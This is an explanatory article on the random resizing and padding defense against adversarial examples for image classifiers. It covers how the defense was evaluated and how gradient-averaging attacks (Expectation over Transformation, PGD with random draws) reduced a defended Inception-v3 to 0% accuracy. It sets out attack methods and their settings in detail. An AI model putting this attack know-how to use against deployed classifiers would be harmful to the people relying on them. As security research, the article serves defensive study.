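# The random resizing and padding defense against adversarial examples, and how it was broken

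## How random resizing and padding was meant to stop adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the simplest defenses, which resizes each image by a random amount and places it at a random spot in a slightly larger frame before classifying it. The method took second place among 107 defenses in a 2017 competition. By February 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had reduced the accuracy of a classifier with this defense to 0%.

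### The attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account on linear classifiers, where it is easiest to see why such a small change can matter. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Each pixel value changes by only ε, but a 299 × 299 color image has 268,203 of them, so the total change in the sum can be large.

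Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the loss L(x, y), a number that is high when the network gives the true label y of image x a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker computes it once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

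$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

One big step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

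$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol Π means moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the attack from several random points. If the attacker instead takes a single full-size step from the original image, the attack is the same as FGSM.

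Two other iterative attacks matter for this defense, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (C&W). Both look for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with another, rather than working within a fixed limit on the size of the change. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear at each iteration and steps toward the nearest boundary. C&W minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty that shrinks as some wrong label overtakes the true one. A setting in the penalty determines how far ahead the wrong label has to get. An image that barely crosses the boundary may stop fooling the classifier if it is altered slightly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that just rounding the pixel values can sometimes defeat an older smallest-change attack, the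 one Carlini and Wagner built on.

All of these attacks can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the classifier must output a label the attacker chose in advance. They all need a network on which to compute gradients. A white-box attacker has the network under attack and knows its defense. If the defense is random, this attacker knows the distribution of the random draws but not the draw the defender will use. An attacker without this access can build the adversarial example on another network, and it often transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

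### The defense, step by step

Take a 299 × 299 image, the usual input size for the networks that Xie and colleagues used. The defense does the following each time an image comes in:

1. Draw a whole number r at random from 299 to 330.
2. Resize the image to r × r.
3. Place it at random inside a 331 × 331 frame and fill the rest with zeros. The left margin can be anything from 0 to 331 − r pixels wide, and so can the top margin.
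4. Classify the 331 × 331 result with the unmodified network.

One size together with one position makes a pattern. At size r there are 331 − r + 1 possible left margins and as many top margins, hence (331 − r + 1)² positions: 33² = 1,089 for an image left at 299, only 4 for one enlarged to 330. Adding up over all sizes gives

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (331 - r + 1)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528$$

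The defense is less unpredictable than the number of possible patterns suggests. If the defense picks the size first, with all 32 sizes equally likely, then each of the four patterns at size 330 has probability 1/32 × 1/4 = 1/128, while each pattern at size 299 has probability 1/34,848. Half of all draws fall on the 16 largest sizes, which have only 1,784 patterns, about 14% of the total. The patterns also resemble one another, because the image is enlarged by at most about 10% and never cropped.

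Xie and colleagues deliberately kept the size changes small, since larger ones would have lowered accuracy on ordinary images. They measured the loss on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. They picked only photographs that all four of their undefended networks classified correctly, so those networks score 100% by selection, and the test can't show any images that the random layers would have corrected. With the random layers in front, accuracy was 97.3% for Inception-v3, 98.3% for a 101-layer ResNet-v2, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 99.2% for a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 trained against adversarial examples. In slides that share the paper's title, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Wang and colleagues attribute the small loss to training, because a network that has learned from a collection as large as ImageNet already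 tolerates some variation in scale and padding.

The method was easy to adopt. It needs no retraining, whereas most of the better defenses of the time required training a large network again. Resizing and padding require almost no computation compared with running the network. The two layers also fit in front of almost any image classifier, including one that already has another defense.

### Why it was expected to work

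The defense was based on a known weakness of iterative attacks. Over many steps on one network, the perturbation overfits to details of that network that other networks don't share, much as a model can overfit its training data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) notes that iterative attacks cause more errors than single-step ones at the same budget but transfer less well. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the defense's inventors, reports results for a budget of 15/255. Iterated FGSM on Inception-v3 fooled that network 99.9% of the time but the related Inception-v4 only 14.8% of the time. Single-step FGSM fooled them 64.6% and 23.5% of the time, respectively. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) still gives overfitting as the reason basic gradient attacks transfer poorly,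 and applies this explanation to FGSM as well as PGD.

From there the argument has three premises:

- An iterative perturbation overfits to the exact layout of the input that the attacker used.
- Resizing and shifting the image destroys the fine structure on which the perturbation depends.
- The attacker has to commit to an image before the defense draws its pattern, and so cannot know the layout in advance.

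If all this is right, an iterative attack should fail even for a white-box attacker.

By construction, the attacker cannot know the random draw. The claim about overfitting had weaker support than it seems. The evidence concerned transfer between networks with different weights, but the defense needs perturbations not to transfer between two layouts of one image in the same network, which is a much smaller difference. The paper's own attack experiments bear on this. An attacker also doesn't need to know the draw if a perturbation works under most layouts, and the defense was later broken with such perturbations.

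Random resizing and padding was expected to work less well against single-step attacks, because they overfit less to the target network than iterative attacks do. To handle single-step attacks, the defense used adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Its random layers were added to an Inception-ResNet-v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples made on other, fixed networks. Tramèr and colleagues reported that this network resists transferred attacks well but white-box iterative attacks badly, and the random layers were meant to protect it against the iterative attacks.

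### The NIPS 2017 competition

The combination was tested publicly in a contest that Google Brain ran for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, with a final deadline of October 1, 2017. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished images, choosing a perturbation limit of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random for each batch of 100. They then ran every defense on the resulting images. A defense's score was the share of images it labeled correctly across all attacks.

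For the entry, Xie and colleagues narrowed the sizes to 310–330, which leaves 3,794 patterns. They averaged the network's predictions over 30 random patterns per image, and for each pattern they flipped the image with probability one half. The thirty passes through the network raised the median time per batch to 126 seconds, from 17 for the same network alone.

The results in the table come from Kurakin and colleagues. The last column is a defense's accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most.

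| Rank | Defense | Score | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (a trained denoiser) | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, with ensemble adversarial training | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes (random perturbation, same base network) | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| 56 | Ensemble adversarial training alone | 0.773 | 0.019 |

Xie and colleagues say their score of 0.924 is based on 156 attacks, which is every attack submitted. The raw scores imply 145, presumably because the rules excluded attacks that failed to process some of the images.

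The gain from 0.773 to 0.924 is large, but it was measured against attackers who knew very little about the defenses. Under the rules, they had to fool an "unknown classifier", and their programs could not query the defenses while building adversarial examples. According to the competition report's description of this entry, the randomization layers were unknown to the attackers.

Tramèr and colleagues had released the base network after the first development round in August, so anyone could compute gradients on it. In their slides, Xie and colleagues argued that the entry had therefore faced a white-box attack, since almost all the top attack teams had taken this network into account. This was true of the network but not of the full defense, because a white-box attacker would also have known about the resizing and padding and could have planned for them.

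The release probably explains part of the gain as well. The base network scored 95.3% in the first development round, before the release, and 77.3% in the final, where one attack reduced its score to under 2%. The attacks had also improved and the images were different, so the release may not account for the whole drop. But many of the final attacks had been fitted to the bare network, and two unexpected extra layers were enough to disrupt a good number of them. The flips and the averaging may have helped too, but no entry in the competition separated their effect from that of the random layout.

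A score averaged over all attacks also gives weak attacks as much weight as strong ones. The strongest attack against this entry reduced its accuracy to 25.2%, even though whoever wrote the attack did not know the layers existed. Some attackers were already close to the right way to attack random layers by accident. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, averaged gradients over random distortions of the image in the untargeted attack to make the examples transfer better.

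Xie and colleagues later showed how much their defense had benefited from attackers not knowing about it. In their 2018 attack paper, they added random resizing and padding to the steps of the method that had won the untargeted track. This raised the success rate from 45.7% to 69.8% against a rebuilt version of their own competition entry, but only from 14.9% to 20.0% against the winning denoiser, which works quite differently. The new attack still made no queries to the defense.

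*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), which describes the follow-up contest in 2018, likewise calls defending against such generic transfer attacks "much simpler" than resisting attacks on a specific model. That contest allowed attackers up to 1,000 queries per image and required every classifier to be deterministic, which would have ruled out this defense as it stood. Attackers in the earlier contest did not know about the random layers, so separate experiments tested the defense against attackers who did.

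## How the authors tested the defense and what the tests missed

For these tests, Xie and colleagues used the same four networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs as before, so each accuracy below is a share of images that the bare network got right before the attack. Xie and colleagues considered three attackers:

- The vanilla attacker does not know about the random layers and computes the adversarial example on the bare network.
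- The single-pattern attacker knows about the layers but attacks through one fixed pattern, with the 299 × 299 image in the center of the frame and 16 pixels of zeros on each side.
- The ensemble-pattern attacker looks for one perturbation that fools the network under 21 fixed patterns at once. Twenty of them combine the sizes 299, 307, 315 and 323 with five positions (the four corners and the center). In the last one the image is enlarged to 331 × 331 and fills the frame.

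The ensemble-pattern attack took so much computation that the authors ran it on only 500 of the images.

The attackers used FGSM with perturbation limits of 2/255, 5/255 and 10/255, as well as DeepFool and C&W, which have no fixed limit. The table gives the accuracy of two defended networks, Inception-v3 and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 that the authors entered in the competition.

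| Attack | Inception-v3, 1 pattern | Inception-v3, 21 patterns | Adversarially trained, 1 pattern | Adversarially trained, 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 63.8% | 41.2% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 53.9% | 34.0% | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 51.8% | 32.8% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.2% | 81.3% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| C&W | 97.4% | 62.9% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

Knowing about the layers did not help an attacker who used only one pattern. The defended Inception-v3's accuracy against C&W was 96.9% in the vanilla scenario and 97.4% in the single-pattern one, but it fell to 62.9% when the attack used 21 patterns.

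The single-step attacks did the most damage to Inception-v3. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the lowest accuracy, 32.8%, as the result of Xie and colleagues' strongest attack. Adversarial training largely made up for this weakness, and no attack in the table took the adversarially trained network below 86.1%. Xie and colleagues regarded the ensemble-pattern attack as very strong and took these results as clear evidence that the defense worked.

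### The one-pixel experiments

Xie and colleagues also tested padding and resizing separately, with almost all of the randomness removed. They first resized the same 500 images to 330 × 330, a size that fits into the 331 × 331 frame in only four positions. In the padding test, the attacker designed adversarial examples against three of these positions, and the defense always used the fourth. In the resizing test, the attacker designed them at 330 × 330, and the defense enlarged them to 331 × 331.

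Changing the layout by one pixel undid most of the iterative attacks. Against DeepFool, Inception-v3 had 97.2% accuracy in the padding test and 99.4% in the resizing test. Against C&W, it had 70.2% and 97.8%. Its accuracy under the same attacks was below 3% on the layouts the attacker had used. In their slides, Xie and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples made for one pattern are hard to transfer to another. If that is true of layouts one pixel apart, a defense with thousands of patterns should be very hard to attack.

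The padding test was easier on the defense than it looks. There were only four possible positions, so a white-box attacker could have attacked all four, but the experiment withheld the one used to test the defense. In slides for a talk that shares their paper's title, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn that a held-out set is not an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defense.

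C&W perturbations computed on three positions still fooled Inception-v3 on about 30% of the images at the fourth. FGSM at 10/255 was almost as effective at the fourth position, leaving 38.8% accuracy there and 34.5% on the three it had used. So perturbations that survive a one-pixel shift exist and aren't hard to find.

### The attack that seemed impossible

The strongest attack Xie and colleagues considered would take all 12,528 patterns into account. They did not test it, and used the 21 fixed patterns as a substitute. Athalye and colleagues quote them as calling the full attack "computationally impossible" and saying that it "may not even converge".

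Using every pattern would have taken an enormous amount of computation. In CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, the *attacks module* runs C&W for up to 1,000 steps by default and repeats the search with different weights on the penalty. Computing a gradient for each of 12,528 patterns at each of 1,000 steps takes about 12.5 million forward and backward passes through the network for one image and one weight.

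But the argument has a hidden premise, that an attacker must go through all the patterns to find a perturbation that works on most of them. An attacker can draw a sample instead. Suppose the attacker wants the gradient averaged over every pattern the defense might use, and estimates it from k patterns drawn at random. The typical error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where σ measures how much the gradient varies from one pattern to another. The total number of patterns does not appear in the formula. Opinion polls work for the same reason: a sample of 1,000 people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. What could make sampling expensive is a large σ, and the patterns here are all slightly enlarged, slightly shifted copies of one image.

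The authors' own results already pointed this way. The defense hardly ever uses any of the 21 patterns in the ensemble. It never enlarges an image to 331, and if all sizes are equally likely, it draws one of the other 20 patterns with probability

$$\frac{5}{32}\left(\frac{1}{33^2} + \frac{1}{25^2} + \frac{1}{17^2} + \frac{1}{9^2}\right) \approx 0.003$$

The defended Inception-v3 misclassified 2.6% of images under the C&W attack when the attacker used one pattern, and 37.1% when the attacker used 21. Nearly all of the additional errors must have occurred under patterns the attacker had never tried. The 37.1% figure comes from only 500 images, but its sampling error is about four percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise.

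The attack also converged without trouble. It reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns it was optimized against, compared with 1.1% when it was optimized against only one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 1.6% with one pattern to 5.8% with 21, but the attack was still very successful.

The gap between 0.6% on the attacker's patterns and 62.9% on the defender's resembles the gap that appears when a model has memorized a small training set. The usual remedy is more varied training data. Athalye and colleagues also conclude that the ensemble attack overfits to its fixed patterns.

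Xie and colleagues noticed that these adversarial examples were much stronger than the earlier ones. They emphasized that a better network helped. Under C&W, the defended ResNet kept 74.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 86.1%. They did not test whether accuracy would keep falling with 50 or 100 patterns, or with new patterns at every step.

The authors also averaged the defended network's predictions over as many as 30 random patterns per image, which should help when an image is misclassified under only a minority of patterns. Averaging made almost no difference against single-step attacks made on the 21-pattern ensemble, so the attacks that succeeded probably did so under most patterns.

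Athalye and colleagues soon broke the defense by averaging gradients over random draws of the resizing and padding. By March 2018, Xie and colleagues were themselves using random patterns in their transfer attack.

### Attacks that stopped at the boundary

The choice of iterative attacks also flattered the defense. C&W looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\right)$$

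Here Z holds the network's raw scores for each label, y is the true label and c is the weight on the penalty. The confidence, κ, is the lead a wrong label must have over the true one before the penalty stops decreasing. If κ is zero, this happens as soon as a wrong label ties with the true one. From then on the attack only tries to make the perturbation smaller, so the adversarial image ends up right at the decision boundary.

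Xie and colleagues took their attacks from CleverHans, which sets the confidence to 0 by default. DeepFool has a similar setting, overshoot, which defaults to 0.02, so the attack goes only about 2% farther than it needs to. The values that Xie and colleagues used are uncertain, but their results are what one would expect from the defaults. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) ask users to report every attack setting, since a high accuracy may mean only that the attack was weak. Two of the defense's inventors, Cihang Xie and Zhishuai Zhang, coauthored that report.

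An example with invented numbers shows how much the confidence matters. Say the true label leads by 10 points on the original image, and a zero-confidence attack removes just over 10. If a new layout makes the perturbation 10% less effective, it removes only about 9 points, and the network gives the right answer again. An attack with a confidence of 5 would remove 15 points on the original image and 13.5 in the new layout, so the network would still be wrong. A zero-confidence test therefore can't show whether a defense destroys the perturbation or barely weakens it.

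Xie and colleagues also tested random changes in hue and brightness, without any resizing or padding, against attackers who did not know about them. With random shifts in hue, Inception-v3 classified 95.0% of the DeepFool images and 72.1% of the C&W images correctly. With random changes in brightness, it classified 79.4% and 34.5% correctly. Xie and colleagues concluded that resizing and padding worked much better than color changes, and their numbers support that. But if a slight change of hue can undo 95% of DeepFool's successes, surviving that attack is weak evidence that a defense works.

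The results for Inception-v3 were an even clearer sign of trouble. With the random layers in place, the network correctly classified 97.3% of the clean images and 98.3% of the vanilla DeepFool images, so an attacker would have caused more errors by leaving the images alone. The difference is about 50 images out of 5,000, which is probably too many to be explained by the random draws, and its cause is unclear. The other three networks did about as well on DeepFool images as on clean ones. In effect, DeepFool was attacking the network without its random layers, and the attack had little effect once those layers were added.

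### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues found related problems in other defenses and introduced a term for them. Researchers already used "gradient masking" for any defense that leaves an attacker without useful gradients, including networks that acquire this property in training. Obfuscated gradients are the special case in which the design of the defense itself makes the gradients useless, although adversarial examples still exist. There are three kinds:

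- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense includes a step that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels has this effect.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defense randomizes the input or the network. An attacker who computes the gradient from a single draw gets a poor estimate of the average.
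- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink toward zero or grow out of control, usually because the defense runs a network many times in a row and feeds each output into the next run.

Random resizing and padding makes the gradients stochastic. The gradient for any one resizing and padding pattern is correct, but an attack that follows it for many steps optimizes the image for that pattern alone.

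Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defense may be masking its gradients, while noting that the list may not cover every case:

1. **Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** With the network and the defense in hand, an iterative attacker should do at least as well as someone who takes one step. If not, the search has probably become stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
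3. **Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.** An attacker who may change an image without limit can make any classifier wrong.
4. **Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not work better than following a useful gradient.
5. **A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.** Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

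On Inception-v3, when each attack used one pattern and was tested on that same pattern, C&W left 1.1% accuracy and FGSM at 10/255 left 34.7%. When the defense drew its own pattern, FGSM became the stronger attack, with accuracy at 51.8% under FGSM and 97.4% under C&W. FGSM was still stronger when the attacker used 21 patterns. Even at its smallest budget, it left 41.2% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for C&W.

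This comparison is not quite fair, because the attacks changed the images by different amounts. FGSM uses the full budget, whereas C&W and DeepFool keep the change small, and a smaller perturbation may not survive a new layout as well. A fairer test would have run FGSM and PGD at the same budget on the same patterns. The sign also disappears for the adversarially trained network with 21 patterns, where C&W left 86.1% accuracy and the best single-step attack left 87.5%.

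Xie and colleagues had expected single-step attacks to do better than iterative ones, because single-step attacks overfit less. Overfitting explains the reversal, but it doesn't make the defense secure against iterative attacks, because the iterative attacker was optimizing for one layout instead of the whole distribution of layouts.

The results show some of the other signs too. DeepFool and C&W could change the images without limit and still failed on most of them, although both attacks also stopped as soon as they fooled their own fixed patterns. For the adversarially trained network, raising FGSM's perturbation limit from 2/255 to 10/255 increased accuracy on the attacked pattern from 86.3% to 90.7%. The defense had not yet drawn a random pattern, so the increase comes from the base network or the crudeness of a single-step attack, not from the random layers.

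In the competition, the attacker who reduced the authors' entry to 25.2% knew nothing of the random layers, but in the authors' own experiments, attackers who did know about them never got the same base network below 86.1%. The competition used different images and allowed larger budgets. Even so, knowing about the defense should have made an attack stronger, so the 25.2% result was a reason to suspect that the white-box tests had been too weak.

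## Attacking the average over all random draws

In July 2017, four months before Xie and colleagues posted their paper on random resizing and padding, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) described the technique that later broke the defense. The paper addressed adversarial images that fool a classifier on screen but often stop working once someone prints and photographs them, because the camera angle, distance and light alter the picture. The attacker can't predict these alterations but can estimate how likely each one is. A white-box attacker facing random layers has an easier version of this problem, because they know the exact distribution of the resizing and padding patterns.

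### Expectation over Transformation

The method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), looks for one perturbation that works well on average over a chosen distribution T of transformations. Against this defense, T is the distribution of the resizing and padding patterns. An untargeted attacker then solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(t(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

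Here δ is the perturbation, the constraint keeps every pixel change within the budget, and E is the average over patterns, weighted by their probabilities. The original, targeted version maximized the average logarithm of the target label's probability. It limited how different the transformed images looked on average, rather than how far any one pixel could move. The logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so even a few patterns that leave the target label unlikely pull the average down.

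To follow the gradient of this average, the attacker doesn't need a formula for it. With 12,528 patterns, the average is just a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(t(x+\delta), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_\delta L(t(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average of ordinary gradients, so a random sample of k patterns gives an estimate of it:

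$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\delta L(t_i(x+\delta), y)$$

This estimate is correct on average for any k, even k = 1. A larger k only makes it less noisy.

Resizing and padding are convenient for the attacker in another way. Once the pattern is fixed, every pixel in the 331 × 331 frame is either zero, a copy of an original pixel or a weighted average of neighboring ones, with weights that don't depend on the image. The transformation is therefore linear. It multiplies the image by a matrix A that depends only on the pattern, and the chain rule gives

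$$\nabla_x L(A_t x, y) = A_t^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(z, y)\Big|_{z = A_t x}$$

The transposed matrix carries the gradient at each pixel of the frame back to the original pixels that contributed to that pixel. Standard software does this automatically. Each sampled gradient is exact for its pattern, and the only noise comes from which patterns the attacker draws.

With a limit on the change to any pixel, the attack runs as follows:

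1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Draw k patterns from the distribution that the defense uses.
3. Apply each pattern to the current image, run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels.
4. Average the k gradients.
5. Take a step that raises the loss for the true label or, in a targeted attack, lowers the loss for the target label.
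6. Move any pixel that has left the budget or the valid range back inside.
7. Repeat from step 2 with new patterns.
8. Test the finished image on patterns drawn independently of the attack.

In the earlier attack, the perturbation overfit to a fixed set of 21 patterns. Drawing new patterns at every step prevents this.

There was already good evidence that this would work. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues had tested EOT on Inception-v3 with random rescaling, shifts, rotation, brightness changes and noise. Xie and colleagues later defended the same network, among others. The EOT tests used targeted examples made from 1,000 ImageNet images, each tried under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the network output the target label 96.4% of the time and the true label 0.9% of the time. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle that the network labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

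These perturbations had no fixed limit per pixel, so the experiment couldn't show what an attacker could do under a small limit. But the paper also reports that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and this defense used a narrow range.

### A two-pattern example

A toy defense with only two patterns, A and B, shows why the average is the right target. The image has two pixels, and the attacker may change each by any amount from −1 to 1. The margin is the true label's lead over its closest rival, so a negative margin means that the classifier gets the image wrong. Suppose the margins are

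$$m_A = 1 - a\cdot\delta, \quad a = (-1, 3) \qquad\qquad m_B = 1 - b\cdot\delta, \quad b = (3, -1)$$

| Perturbation δ | Margin under A | Margin under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best against A alone, (−1, 1) | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Best against the average, (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An attacker who considers only pattern A lowers the first pixel, which reduces the margin under A by 1 but raises it under B by 3. This attack is very strong under A but makes the classifier safer under B, so it fails half the time. An attacker who follows the average gradient, (1, 1), has a weaker attack under A but fools the classifier every time.

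Suppose the attacker draws only one pattern per step, and the draws happen to alternate. With raw gradients and a step size of 0.1, a step on A moves δ by (−0.1, 0.3) and a step on B moves it by (0.3, −0.1). Together they move it by (0.2, 0.2), along the average gradient. After eight steps both margins are −0.6.

The same procedure fails with PGD as usually written, which keeps only the sign of each gradient. A step on A moves δ by (−0.1, 0.1) and a step on B moves it by (0.1, −0.1), so the two cancel. If the attacker starts from zero, the changes to the two pixels stay equal and opposite, whatever order the patterns are drawn in. The two margins then always add up to 2, so they can't both be negative. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign solves the problem. With 30 draws per step, the averaged gradient has the correct sign in both pixels 99.5% of the time.

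The example is deliberately unfavorable because A and B conflict on both pixels. The defense's real patterns are nearly identical, so they should conflict much less. It is hard to predict how much less, so an attacker has to test whether one draw per step is enough.

### The attack of February 2018

Athalye and colleagues ran EOT against the defense on Inception-v3. They used 1,000 random ImageNet images, a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a random target label for each image, which makes the attack harder than an untargeted one. They counted an image as misclassified only if the defended network got it wrong in all ten random draws. The attack succeeded on 100% of the images and left an accuracy of 0.0%. The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried, on different images and with a larger budget, had left an accuracy of 32.8%.

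The ten-draw rule makes this a strong result. If the network had been right in even 0.1% of draws, ten draws on each of 1,000 images would have produced about ten correct answers. Averaging the predictions over 30 patterns, as the competition entry did, could hardly have helped the undefended Inception-v3, because almost none of its predictions were correct.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings of the 2018 attack in its appendix. The attack took up to 1,000 steps and averaged the gradient over 30 draws at each, for a total of up to 30,000 gradient computations per image. The supposedly impossible attack on all 12,528 patterns would need about 400 times as many for the same number of steps.

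A skeptic could still have defended part of the original argument by suggesting that the attack worked because it had gone through most of the patterns. If the defense draws all 32 sizes equally often, 30,000 draws include about three quarters of the patterns at least once.

### One draw per step

Gao and colleagues ruled this out by rerunning the attack for only 200 steps, with one new pattern per step. The attack again succeeded on 100% of the images. Two hundred draws cover at most 1.6% of the patterns, so nearly every pattern the defense could use was new to the attacker.

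The rerun was untargeted, and the defended network made one prediction per image instead of ten, both of which made it easier than the original. Gao and colleagues note that targeted attacks are more likely to benefit from averaging, because their goal is stricter and more precise gradients can help. So the rerun doesn't show that 200 single draws would have been enough for the original targeted attack.

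Why would one draw per step be enough? Taking many steps is itself a way of averaging. If each step adds a small multiple α of the raw gradient, then after N steps the perturbation is

$$\delta_N = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{t_i}(\delta_{i-1}) \approx \alpha N \left(\bar{g} + \text{an error of about } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where the barred g is the gradient averaged over all patterns and σ again measures how much the gradient varies between them. The approximation holds as long as the steps are small enough that the average gradient changes little along the way and the perturbation stays inside its budget. Two hundred steps with one draw each then work much like a few steps with many draws each. Engineers train neural networks on the same principle, using a small random batch of the training data at every step.

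This may not fully explain the result. The *Appendix* lists a step size of 0.1 for both attacks and writes PGD with sign steps. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a sign step of 0.1 is larger than the whole range in which a pixel may move, about 0.062. Every step would move each pixel to one edge of its range and erase the effect of earlier steps, leaving nothing to average. If the code multiplied the raw gradient by 0.1, the explanation works. If it took sign steps on that scale, the more likely reason is that gradients under different patterns mostly agree, so the gradient under almost any pattern gives the attacker a good direction.

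Averaging several draws at each step was enough to break the defense, but it wasn't necessary. Gao and colleagues describe their version as an attack without EOT, which is accurate in that it doesn't average within a step. It still has the same objective, because the gradient from one random pattern is an estimate of the average gradient with k = 1. The attacker only had to run PGD on the defended classifier with its random layers switched on. The single-pattern attack in the original evaluation had switched them off by fixing the pattern.

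Gao and colleagues got similar results against four other defenses that earlier attackers had broken by averaging over random samples. With one draw per step, they achieved success rates from 96.1% to 100%. For a defense that classifies random crops of the image, they had to reduce the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 to reach 99.0%. An attacker who had tried only the larger step might have concluded that averaging was essential.

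Averaging over several draws within each step does help when the defense is more random. Gao and colleagues tested a classifier that adds strong random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. A targeted attack using 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws in each, and 34.8% of the time when it took 1,000 steps with one draw in each.

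Plain EOT can also be too weak. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes a much more varied defense, which applies a tuned selection of random transformations, and tests it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The usual EOT attack reduced the defense's accuracy by 19%, whereas an improved attack reduced it by 83%. A failed EOT attack is therefore not good evidence that a random defense is robust. This concern doesn't apply to resizing and padding, because EOT succeeded against it.

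### The version with adversarial training

The 0.0% is for Inception-v3 with the random layers alone, not for the strongest version of the defense, in which Xie and colleagues put the same layers in front of an adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues note in their summary that the defense was proposed for use with adversarial training, but their section on it gives no result for the combination, and the paper's appendices cover two other defenses. Gao and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3. In slides for a conference talk, Athalye and colleagues say that they had "not usually" tried the defenses with adversarial training, and that the combination is sometimes worse than adversarial training alone.

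The combination would probably have been broken too. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the adversarially trained network without the random layers had an accuracy of 0.9% under C&W and 0.2% under DeepFool, although neither attack had a fixed limit on the perturbation. The random layers were supposed to make up for this weakness, but the EOT result shows that they don't stop an iterative attacker on Inception-v3.

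In their slides, Athalye and colleagues also argue that combining weak defenses usually doesn't help unless there is an argument that each covers the other's weaknesses. Xie and colleagues had such an argument, but the part about randomness stopping iterative attacks no longer holds. Still, the adversarially trained network resisted single-step attacks much better than Inception-v3, and it might have kept some accuracy at a budget of 8/255, though how much is unknown without a measurement.

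### Nine defenses from one conference

Random resizing and padding was one of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that Athalye and colleagues examined. They chose papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. They left out ensemble adversarial training, from the same conference, because its inventors claimed robustness only against black-box attacks.

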